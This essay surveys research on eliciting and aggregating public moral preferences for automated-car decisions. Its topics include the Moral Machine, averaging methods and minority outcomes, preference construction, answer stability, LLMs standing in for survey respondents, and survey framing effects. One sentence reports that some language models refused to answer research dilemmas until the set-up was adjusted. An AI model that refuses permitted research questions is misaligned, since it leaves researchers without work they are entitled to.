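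Country averages can hide much disagreement. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) examined surveys from 29 countries about driverless cars, robotic surgery and job losses, and found that more than 93% of the variation in attitudes was between people in the same country. That share might differ for moral dilemmas, because being comfortable in a driverless car is different from judging whom it should spare. If it is similar, though, giving each country its own R would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

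### The people missing from the sample

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part. About 493,000 of them filled in an optional questionnaire about themselves, and most were men, had gone to college and were in their 20s or 30s. A huge number of answers makes random error tiny, but it does not reduce the error that comes from who answered.

To check how much this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population by gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same except for the preference between pedestrians and passengers, which is the closest to the choices carmakers face. Reweighting also can't correct for characteristics that nobody measured, such as enthusiasm for driverless cars. The makeup of the sample affects confusion costs too. Women and people answering as outsiders gave higher costs in Chan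 and colleagues' survey, so a sample with too few of either group would produce a different matrix.

Even a sample that matches the population can be unreliable for small groups. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples but used the term inconsistently. As a warning, Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys in which one agency found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%, with no such gap for the majority group.

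Suppose 1% of a city's residents use wheelchairs. A representative sample of 500 would contain about five of them, too few to learn what wheelchair users want. Researchers can recruit extra wheelchair users to get a better estimate, but they normally weight the group back down to 1% when they combine everyone's answers, so the extra recruits don't give wheelchair users more influence on the overall result.

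### The researchers' own advice

Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the Moral Machine data as the final word on what society prefers. In Behavioral Scientist, the Moral Machine team added that engineers should not code the answers into cars. They suggest the data can help governments anticipate public reactions. For example, a government that adopts Germany's ban on distinguishing between people by age should be ready to explain it when a car first sacrifices a child in a dilemma.

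The team also suggests using public preferences as a tiebreaker when experts disagree. Their example is the German ethics commission's rule on offsetting victims, which they read as an attempt to combine two contradictory opinions. But the commission argued that the two are compatible. Its members did disagree about cases where a car can't save everyone already in danger, so those might be a better example.

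The Moral Machine couldn't supply a value for R in any case. Its scenarios assumed that the car recognised every character perfectly and that every death was certain, so visitors never had to weigh a missed pedestrian against a needless stop.

### A car that consults models of voters

Three of the Moral Machine's researchers also helped to design a system that would use its data to make decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, start from the observation that philosophers have not agreed on the right principles. They propose to use society's opinions in their place, in four steps:

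1. **Collect comparisons.** They took 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors, or about 14 each.
2. **Learn a model of each voter.** They describe every outcome by 23 features, such as the number of girls involved and whether the victims are passengers. The software gives each voter a weight for every feature, choosing the weights that best explain that person's choices. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features.
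3. **Average the weights** over all voters, which can happen long before the car meets a dilemma.
4. **Decide.** In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest. It does this only if it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle the matter.

In the second step, the probability that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

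P(x over z) = Φ(score of x − score of z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 84%, and a lead of 3 gives 99.9%.

Here is an invented case with three voters and two features. Staying on course kills one pedestrian, and swerving kills two passengers.

| Voter | Weight per pedestrian killed | Weight per passenger killed | Score for staying | Score for swerving |
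| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | −3 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Ben | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Carla | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | −1.67 | −1 | −1.67 | −2 |

The car stays on course, as Ben and Carla prefer. Now suppose Ana's weights are three times as large, −9 and −3. She still ranks every pair of outcomes the same way, but the model assigns a higher probability to her choosing the outcome she prefers. The average scores become −3.67 for staying and −3.33 for swerving, so the car swerves, although two of the three voters want it to stay. Averaging therefore gives more influence to people whose answers follow a strict pattern than to people who are torn. That is hard to justify, since someone may be torn because they take both deaths seriously.

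Such reversals seem uncommon in the real data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a vote among the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten.

This test shows that the average represents the individual models well, but those models may not represent the people accurately, because fourteen answers are few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with ten features, 30 comparisons per voter led to the correct group decision 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4%. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out, and point to a later method that improves each voter's model with information from the others. They describe a related project at a Pittsburgh food charity, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many made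 as many as 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted about 90% of their choices.

The researchers also proved that most common voting rules would pick the same winner in the fourth step. The proof applies to the single averaged model, so the designers had already chosen how to combine the votes when they averaged the weights.

### How averaging treats a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined that averaging step. They imagine a population with a majority and a minority, each of which agrees internally. A group's weights form an arrow, and the angle between the two arrows shows how much the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree about half of all pairs of outcomes, and at 180 degrees about every pair. The researchers give all arrows the same length, which removes the advantage that Ana had. The minority's share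 of the disputes it wins is then

(angle between the majority and the average) / (angle between the majority and the minority).

If the minority is 30% of the population and the groups are 90 degrees apart, the average is about 23 degrees from the majority, so the minority wins 26% of the disputes. At 150 degrees apart, the average is only 19 degrees from the majority, and the minority's share drops to about 13%. The more the groups disagree, the further the minority's share of wins falls below 30%.

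These figures assume honest answers. If people know that their answers will be averaged, they can exaggerate to pull the average their way, and the majority can always exaggerate enough to bring it back to exactly what it wants. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium, where neither group can gain by changing its answer. In the example at 150 degrees, the minority would drop from 13% to zero. When the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed, no equilibrium exists, so at least one group can always gain by changing its answer.

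Visitors to the Moral Machine had no reason to exaggerate, because nothing depended on their answers. People would have a reason if a survey determined how real cars behave, and a motoring organisation, for example, could advise its members on how to answer. However, the result assumes that people know roughly the average and the size of each group, and real populations don't divide into two uniform blocs.

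It is also debatable whether a minority should win disputes in proportion to its size, since ordinary majority votes don't guarantee that either. The objection is more serious when one group has far more at stake. If a survey asks how bad it is to mistake a wheelchair user for a static object, everyone's answer counts equally, but the few people who use wheelchairs bear nearly all the harm.

Other ways of combining answers also have problems. Taking the median of each weight gives no individual a reason to exaggerate, but if people form two groups, each with identical answers, the larger group wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Another method, which economists call random dictatorship, draws one person at random and uses that person's weights. A 30% minority then has a 30% chance of getting its way, and nobody gains by lying, but critics object that the method leaves too much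 to chance and ignores everyone else. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can reconcile opposed values, and suggest that people may also need ways to debate them. In a debate, wheelchair users could explain what others have overlooked, which they can't do when their existing answers are averaged.

### Choosing an average for confusion costs

The choice of formula matters even without organised groups or dishonest answers. Suppose two people are asked how many times worse it is to miss a person than to raise a false alarm, and one answers 100 and the other 1,000,000. Their answers imply probability thresholds for reporting a person of about 1% and 0.0001%.

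Chan and colleagues average the exponents, which gives a much lower result than the ordinary average. A researcher could also reverse the question and ask how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. The same people would then answer 1/100 and 1/1,000,000, and the ordinary average of those answers is about 1/200.

| Method | Combined R | Threshold for reporting a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 500,050 | 0.0002% |
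| Average of the exponents | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Ordinary average, question reversed | 200 | 0.5% |

The lower answer barely affects the ordinary average. Changing it from 100 to 10,000 would raise the result by only 1%. If the researcher reverses the question, the higher answer barely affects the average instead. Averaging the exponents gives 10,000 whichever way the researcher asks, and a tenfold change by either person has the same effect. These are good technical reasons to prefer averaging the exponents.

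Choosing how to combine people's answers is a value judgment. A pedestrian might argue that when one person in two considers a mistake catastrophic, the car should lean towards that person's view. A passenger who has to sit through the false alarms might argue the opposite. With more than two respondents, the median is another option. If three people answered 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000, the median would be 1,000, while averaging the exponents and converting back would give about 4,600. The person who answered 1,000,000 could have said a billion without changing the median, which protects the result from exaggeration but also disregards how strongly that person feels. Whoever chooses the method should at least publish the result under each alternative.

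### Why a preference doesn't settle what is right

Even if researchers solved all the problems of sampling and averaging, they would know what people prefer, which doesn't by itself imply what a car ought to do. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that one of the Moral Machine's researchers described its purpose as purely descriptive, although he and two colleagues also worked on the proposal to automate decisions with its data. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that the utilities one study inferred from Moral Machine answers only measure what individuals prefer, whereas utilitarian philosophers want to maximise something they consider valuable in itself.

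*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts moral questions with a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess came very close to the true weight, which anyone could check on a scale, but no such measurement exists for a moral judgment. The paper gives the example of prejudice against Roma people, which is wrong even though most of the population shares it in some parts of Europe. A model that learned from people there could inherit the prejudice.

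Noothigattu and colleagues cite an argument that combining many people's views may correct individuals' moral mistakes, because one person's errors cancel out another's. This works when the errors are random, but averaging preserves a bias that most people share, and a larger sample only measures that bias more precisely. Moral Machine respondents' preference for sparing executives over homeless people might be such a bias.

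The most modest reply from defenders of public input is that public judgment should be one input among several. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" method that combines ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgment. This avoids treating a view's popularity as proof that it is right, but it doesn't specify what happens when the public and the experts disagree, so officials could cite the public only when it suits them.

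Another reply is to let rights limit which preferences count. Noothigattu and colleagues already put legal constraints ahead of the vote, and they concede that features such as gender and profession may have no place in such decisions. A country that followed the German rules would exclude age, gender and physical condition, and probably social status by the same reasoning. The public could still express a view on how to weigh passengers against pedestrians, or on whether people who cross illegally should get less protection. This reply handles the Roma example well, since a right against discrimination doesn't depend on a majority. But like the German and British rules, it doesn't settle R.

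Public judgment can also serve as a test of legitimacy. On this view, a rule that governs everyone on the street should be one that most of them can accept once they have heard the reasons for it, although majority acceptance doesn't make the rule right. If most people reject it, the authorities should reconsider it or explain why they are going ahead. Awad and colleagues argue more practically that ethicists' solutions would be useless if citizens rejected them and refused to use the cars. But people may tolerate a rule only because they have no alternative, so sales figures and ridership are poor evidence of legitimacy. Surveys alone don't make a rule legitimate either. Tahaei and colleagues note that a well-known ladder of citizen participation places attitude surveys on the fourth of eight rungs, as a form of consultation.

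### Language models as substitutes for respondents

If a language model could predict people's answers, researchers could question it instead of recruiting thousands of participants. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models on Moral Machine dilemmas. The answers from proprietary models, and from open models with more than 10 billion parameters, were relatively close to human preferences.

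A larger study by Takemoto (2026), *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, measured how far 75 model configurations were from average human preferences on the nine factors. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the distance by about 21%, so halving it would take a model roughly a thousand times as large. Models that reasoned at length before answering came closer to human preferences, especially the smaller ones. Nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be closer.

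Even a close match would have limited value. The human averages come from the Moral Machine's self-selected visitors, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce the gaps in that sample. A model could also have a small total distance from those averages while reversing a weak preference, such as people's slight preference for pedestrians over passengers.

Models also tend not to reproduce the disagreement between people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' preferences are often exaggerated and almost deterministic where human answers are more graded. Visitors to the Moral Machine spared the older group about a quarter of the time, but a model that always spares the younger group would never give that minority answer. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) describes similar results for organ allocation, where models showed little of the indecision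 that people express.

Researchers have tried to represent particular groups by giving a language model a persona. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) used seven characteristics, including age, religion and income. Personas change the answers, but so does the language of the prompt, so it is hard to know whether a change reflects the group or the wording. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that some models refused to answer until researchers adjusted the set-up. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes the models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent.

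Models could still help researchers find confusing questions before a survey begins. To show that models can do more, researchers would have to publish a model's predictions for a group nobody has surveyed, including how divided the group is, and then survey it. Accurate predictions would make the model a useful forecasting tool, but part of the argument for asking the public was that people exposed to a risk deserve a say, and predicting their answers correctly doesn't give them one.

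### Evidence that could narrow the dispute

Nobody has yet shown how much the choice of sample and averaging method affects driving. Researchers could ask a random sample of the population for R, with extra cyclists, wheelchair users and older pedestrians, and put the same questions to online volunteers. They could then combine each set of answers in several ways and simulate the same driving software with each resulting value. If injuries and needless stops barely changed for any group, the choice of averaging method would matter little in practice. If one method left wheelchair users noticeably worse off, its supporters would have to justify that result.

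An experiment could also measure how much people exaggerate their answers to pull the average their way. A city that had agreed to use residents' answers in its robotaxis could first run a pilot in which a random half of the participants knew their answers would count and the other half answered for research only. More extreme answers in the first half would suggest exaggeration.

Researchers could also partly test the claim about legitimacy. After the city chose a setting, they could ask the people who had wanted a different one whether they accepted it. They could find out which procedure makes an unwanted setting easier to accept by randomly assigning participants either to fill in only a questionnaire or to take part in a discussion as well.

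## Whether people have stable values to report

Every way of combining people's answers assumes that each person already has an opinion to report. Suppose a city asks a resident how many needless stops she would accept to avoid one missed pedestrian, and she says 100. She may have held that opinion for years, or she may have formed it when asked, from whatever came to mind, such as a bus that braked hard that morning. In the second case, the city has helped create the opinion it meant to measure.

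### Reading an answer off or building one

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (1980), call the first possibility "an article of faith" among researchers who study values. On this view, people have reasonably well-defined opinions about what is desirable, even if they have never put them into numbers, and careful questioning brings those opinions out. If the resident gives a different number a few days later, the difference is measurement error.

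The rival view is that people construct many of their preferences while they answer. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argues that when a choice is complex and unfamiliar, people use shortcuts rather than consult a "master list" of what they want. For example, they start from a conspicuous number and adjust it, or choose by the most important feature.

Much of the evidence for construction comes from gambling. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets:

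- an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one set a higher price on the other, which offered a chance to win 79 chips. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the odds when choosing and on the winnings when naming a price, so they start from 79 chips and don't lower the price enough.

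Someone who answers from a stored ranking should rank the bets the same way in both tasks. Economists repeated the experiment with higher stakes and stricter controls, expecting the reversals to disappear, but they persisted. Researchers eventually eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A survey about automated cars has none of these, and respondents never learn how their answers affect what a car does to pedestrians.

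Slovic also describes a reversal involving road deaths. When respondents chose between two highway safety programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who answered $40 million for the programme that saved more lives, for example, should reject it at its actual cost of $55 million. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose it. A driving survey can likewise pose a choice, such as whether a car should brake for a 2% chance of a pedestrian, or ask people to fill in a value for R. If driving surveys work the same way, people's choices will imply a higher R than the numbers they state.

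Fischhoff writes in *Value Elicitation* (1991) that researchers risk reading too much or too little into what people say, depending on their assumptions about what people have in their heads. One of his examples is a survey that asked people to recall the last time in the past month they had tired easily, and to say what they would have paid to avoid it that one time. A researcher who believes in stored values might treat a hurried reply as a firm conviction, while one who believes that people construct everything might dismiss a real conviction as a product of the question.

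### Firm values without a number

A middle position is that people hold firm basic values but have no ready answer to an unfamiliar trade-off. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006), write that people can't know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. The resident may be certain that cars must protect pedestrians and that a car which stops every hundred metres is useless, but she may never have considered how she would trade pedestrian safety against fewer stops.

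Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, report an experiment that fits this position. The researchers asked people to rate how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for the other. The two groups gave nearly the same multiples, although the second group's should have been 100 times as large if people had a dollar figure in mind. The first group rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times the standard, which implies a value of $910,000, and the second rated it at 0.89 times, which implies $8,900. People agreed closely on how the causes compared with one another, but they apparently had no dollar value for any of them.

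This is partly good news for surveys of confusion costs, because a car uses only the ratios between costs. Chan and colleagues' participants rated every mistake against one standard, the mistake of taking a car for a bus. If they had been given a different standard and set the sliders the same way, the car would have behaved the same. But the 34 items were all deaths, which are fairly easy to compare. Setting R requires comparing a possible death with a needless stop, and people may know that ratio no better than they know the price of a death.

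Gregory and colleagues conclude that if the number doesn't exist before the interview, researchers should help people construct it rather than try to uncover it. They propose working with small groups of stakeholders, fewer than 100 people in all, who list what matters to them and weigh the items against each other while researchers frequently check their answers for consistency. For example, a resident might say that missing a pedestrian is 50 times as bad as causing a minor rear-end collision, and that such a collision is 10 times as bad as a needless stop. Those answers imply an R of 500. If she gave 100 when asked directly, the interviewer would point out the conflict and let her decide which answer to change.

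The method produces answers that people can explain, but it also gives the interviewer influence over those answers. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who saw this problem in medicine. If patients form their preferences while the doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to construct those preferences and has to avoid dominating the patient. MacLean's point also weakens Jason Millar's argument for letting owners choose their car's settings, which relied on a comparison with medical consent. A dealer who explains the settings could shape the choice the owner is supposed to make alone.

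### Asking the same people again

Asking a question again is a simple way to find out how firm the answer is. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave the same people sacrificial dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, in three rounds about a week apart. Between 8% and 20% of participants reversed their answer on whether somebody should sacrifice some people to save others.

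An earlier project, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), compared judgments about such dilemmas with answers to two questionnaires about people's general moral outlook. All three types of judgment were about equally stable. This counts somewhat against the middle position, on which one might expect the general answers to be steadier because they are closer to basic values. However, a questionnaire item is an imperfect measure of a basic value. Rehren also found that the changes in judgment were hard to explain as people changing their minds for reasons.

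Surveys about AI usually ask people to choose between two outcomes, rather than between acting and doing nothing. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, therefore tested choices between two outcomes, though about kidney allocation rather than driving. Participants saw descriptions of two patients and decided which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many people depended on them.

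The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for a second, and asked them to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Many dropped out or missed sessions, so the results come from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. The same six pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The software changed the order of the features and the side of the screen each patient appeared on, to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

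Response stability is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer when the same question is repeated. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. In the second study, three of the repeated pairs were easy and three divided the participants:

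| Pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability | Median response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 5 seconds |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 5 seconds |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 6 seconds |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 7 seconds |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 7 seconds |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 6 seconds |

On the controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer about 12–14% of the time. Individual stability scores ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs. In the smaller study, stability on the pairs meant to be controversial was higher, at 90–95%, but only one of those pairs really divided people.

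Highly stable answers may still be constructed from scratch each time, because the same question brings the same considerations to mind. Retesting measures how repeatable an answer is, so to learn whether the answer existed beforehand, researchers also have to vary the question, as in the casino experiment.

### Why people waver

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the second study, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On the most evenly divided pair, such answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others.

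Close calls explain more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for every patient. The closer two patients' scores were, the more often the participant wavered between them. One possible objection is that the weights came partly from the same wavering answers they were supposed to explain. A follow-up study in 2025 avoided this problem by estimating the weights from other pairs only, and again found less stability on difficult pairs.

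This makes R hard to measure, because the difficult questions are the informative ones. Almost everybody would want a car to brake at a 50% probability of a pedestrian and to drive on at one in a billion, so asking about those probabilities reveals little about R. If someone would want the car to brake at 5% but not at 2%, their R is between 19 and 49. To get a more exact figure, a researcher has to ask about 3% and 4%, where that person is most likely to waver.

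She may also be indifferent between braking and driving on in that range. Her view could then be stable even if her answers changed from day to day, and a survey should let her say that she has no preference. Boerstler and colleagues add that the people affected by the decision won't be indifferent, which is as true of pedestrians as of kidney patients.

The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers and checked how often two models of the same person agreed. In the second study, they agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. The real difference is probably larger, because each single-session model was trained on only 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people were trained on all of a person's sessions and so contained less random error. Even for an artificial participant that followed fixed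 rules, models of different sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time.

### A change of mind or noise

The resident might raise her R from 100 to 1,000 because she met a neighbour who uses a wheelchair and thought about what a missed detection would mean for him. Or she might raise it because she slept badly. A city should probably respect the first change and ignore the second, but the survey records the same two numbers in both cases.

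Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in the follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, which was also about kidneys. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. People who persist with a repetitive survey may be more careful than those who quit, so the true rates could be higher.

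The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, to find out whether the weights behind the choices had changed. They then split participants at the median on both measures:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Weights between sessions | People | Typical pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Started with few features and relied on even fewer |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Started with more features and gradually simplified |
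| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their importance |

Splitting each measure at the median puts about half the participants in its "less steady" group by definition, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. The patterns are more useful, but each has at least two explanations. People who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor their later answers. People whose weights kept changing may have been answering partly at random or still forming a view.

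Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include the reason for a change. This supports using workshops and interviews, where someone can ask people why they changed their choices. People sometimes invent reasons afterwards, so the reasons they give are useful evidence but not proof.

When the researchers trained a model on each person's choices and tested it on other choices by the same person, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. Predictions for the least steady group also tended to get worse over time. A car that learned such an owner's preferences in a single session might soon stop matching them.

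### What three answers can fix

If people waver at random, repeating the question helps. Suppose a person departs from her usual choice 14% of the time, as on the controversial kidney pairs. A survey that asks once will record the wrong answer 14% of the time. If it asks on three separate occasions and keeps the majority answer, it goes wrong only when at least two of the three answers depart from her usual one:

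3 × 0.14² × 0.86 + 0.14³ ≈ 0.053

The error falls to about 5%. With five answers it would be about 2%.

The calculation assumes that the three answers are independent. If the resident remembers her earlier answers, or gives all three in the same bad mood, the second and third add little. It also assumes that everyone wavers equally. If half the people never waver and the other half depart from their usual choice 28% of the time, the average is still 14%, but the majority of three answers is now wrong about 10% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a person who is evenly torn, because she has no usual choice to find.

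Repeating a question can't remove bias, because a systematic influence pushes every answer in the same direction. If a question's wording gives someone a 70% chance of choosing an answer she would reject on reflection, asking three times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to 78%. The result is more consistent but less faithful to her considered view. Only a different wording, or a conversation about why she answered as she did, could reveal the problem.

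### Steady groups of wavering people

A city that wants one setting for all its robotaxis can reply that it doesn't need each resident to be consistent. If some people happen to answer too high on a given day and others too low, the average may hardly move. Suppose each person's R typically varies from day to day by a factor of three in either direction. Averaging the exponents over 520 people, the size of Chan and colleagues' sample, would leave an error of only about 5%.

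Majorities on yes-or-no questions are also fairly robust to people wavering. If 60% of residents usually want the car to brake in some situation, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time, about 57% will say "brake" on any given day. The majority looks smaller than it is, but it doesn't reverse.

Boerstler and colleagues are less confident about group results. In the most evenly divided kidney pair, participants chose one patient 52.9% of the time, and they argue that unstable answers make it hard to be certain of this narrow lead. The small sample is probably a bigger problem, because with only 52 people, a different set of participants could easily have favoured the other patient even if everyone had answered consistently.

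The reply is persuasive when people's errors are unrelated, but some influences affect everybody at once. If a robotaxi killed a child in the week of the survey, most residents would probably raise their R, and a larger sample would not cancel this out. The reply also doesn't apply to personal settings. When an owner turns the ethical knob described by Contissa and colleagues, their answer isn't averaged with anyone else's, so the car would keep whatever setting the owner happened to prefer that day.

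### A repeated study of driving

Boerstler and colleagues warn that choices about automated vehicles might produce very different results from choices about who receives a kidney. People are more familiar with driving than with organ allocation, which could make their answers more stable, but they might find it harder to judge small probabilities than to compare two patients.

Researchers could test whether people have stable values by asking several hundred road users to take part in five sessions over two months. Each session would show short street scenes with a stated probability that a person is ahead, and participants would choose between braking, carrying on and having no preference. The researchers would repeat some scenes without telling participants. In a few of these, the choice would be obvious. The others would be near each participant's threshold for braking, estimated from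 the first session. In the last session, the software would show participants some of the answers they had changed and ask why. If it asked earlier, participants might try to look consistent from then on.

The researchers could then calculate R for each person and for the whole group in each session, run the same perception network with each session's group value, and count the missed pedestrians and false alarms. If individuals' R values varied between sessions but the counts stayed nearly the same, a single large survey would be repeatable enough for a shared setting, though not for an owner's personal one. If the counts changed noticeably, a city would need to survey people more than once and use their reasons to judge whether their views had changed.

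## How the question changes the answer

Anyone who writes a survey about automated cars, even one with repeated questions, has to decide how long people get to answer, whose place they imagine themselves in and which answers they can choose. Researchers have varied these features in experiments, mostly with crash dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine. They didn't ask participants for R, how many times worse it is to miss a person than to raise a false alarm, but a survey about R would require the same decisions.

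### Five seconds or thirty

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, ran seven studies on how such features affect people's choices. In the first study, an automated car could stay on course and kill a pedestrian or swerve and kill its only passenger. Participants clicked on the outcome they thought programmers should choose. A countdown gave some of them five seconds and the others thirty. Of those with five seconds, 21.5% chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with thirty.

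The researchers explain the difference with dual-process theory. On this theory, quick, emotional judgments tend to follow simple moral rules, such as not harming an innocent pedestrian, while slower thinking gives more weight to consequences. The first study couldn't test that explanation, because either choice would kill one person. In the third study the car had two passengers, and the effect of time looked much larger. Among people who imagined being the pedestrian, 4.3% sacrificed the pedestrian under time pressure, compared with 60% who had more time. However, the study's six groups averaged only 48 people each.

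Frank and colleagues excluded participants in a way that makes these differences hard to interpret. In the first study they recruited 807 people but analysed only 609. The software accepted answers after the countdown had ended, so the researchers dropped people in the five-second group who took more than seven seconds and people in the thirty-second group who took less than seven. This weakened the random assignment, because people who decide quickly may differ from those who decide slowly, regardless of the countdown.

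Suppose the countdown has no effect. Half of people decide quickly, and 20% of them sacrifice the pedestrian. The other half decide slowly, and 40% of them do. If researchers keep only the quick answers from one group and only the slow answers from the other, they will find rates of 20% and 40% and might attribute the difference to the countdown. Two of the later studies suggest this is a real concern. Neither had a time-pressure condition, but people who took longer to answer were still more likely to sacrifice the pedestrian.

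The seventh study, run in a Danish laboratory with 128 people, avoided the problem. Its software enforced the time limits, so the researchers could keep everyone in the analysis. Averaged over all dilemmas and viewpoints, people with five seconds to decide sacrificed the pedestrians about 42% of the time, compared with about 50% for people with up to a minute. Time pressure therefore probably has some effect, but a smaller one than the first study suggested. This gap is less certain than it looks, because the 10,752 decisions analysed came from only 128 people.

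Other experiments have had mixed results. In *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019), participants chose which of two people or animals on the road to spare. The researchers found no systematic difference between people who had about four seconds to choose and people who had unlimited time. When they cut the limit to between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds, the preference for sparing younger people weakened. They couldn't tell whether the rush had interrupted people's moral thinking or had made them press the wrong button or misjudge somebody's age.

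When people have very little time to react, mistakes clearly affect what they do. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including one on 32 drivers who had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When the drivers could avoid five pedestrians without hitting anyone else, only 62.5% did so, but this does not show that the rest wanted to hit the pedestrians.

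### The pedestrian's place or the passenger's

Frank and colleagues also told participants to imagine that they were the pedestrian, the passenger or an observer. In the first study, 22.8% of those imagining themselves as the pedestrian chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 32.4% of imagined passengers and 30.7% of observers. People were more likely to save whoever they imagined being, but most imagined passengers still chose to save the pedestrian. The outsiders and passengers in Chan and colleagues' survey differed in the same direction.

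In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) tested whether the effect of viewpoint persists when more lives are at stake. In four experiments with 1,390 people in total, each participant kept one viewpoint throughout and had up to 15 seconds per dilemma. Two experiments set one passenger against one, two, five or ten pedestrians, and the other two set one pedestrian against the same numbers of passengers.

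At every ratio, people who imagined themselves as the pedestrian were more willing to sacrifice the passengers than people who imagined themselves as the passenger were. But most people in the passenger's place still wanted the car to sacrifice them to save a group of pedestrians, and most in the pedestrian's place accepted their own death to save several passengers. Viewpoint affected how many lives had to be at stake before people put the larger group first.

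Participants might have said this only to appear unselfish. Mayer and colleagues checked with a fifth experiment, in which 1,380 people imagined being a pedestrian whose death would save five passengers. One group said directly whether the car should kill the five passengers to save the pedestrian. The others saw a statement that it should, alongside one about their month of birth, such as "I was born in November or December". They reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two statements, or with both or neither, which hid their individual views.

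About 15.8% of Germans are born in those two months, so the researchers could work backwards from the group's answers. If 40% of people want the car to save them, the share answering "both or neither" should be

0.40 × 0.158 + 0.60 × 0.842 ≈ 57%.

If 60% want the car to save them, the share should be about 43%. The hidden answers implied that 40.1% wanted the car to kill the five passengers, almost the same as the 41.0% who said so directly. The experiment could have missed a gap of a few percentage points, but wanting to look good doesn't explain why the majority chose to sacrifice themselves.

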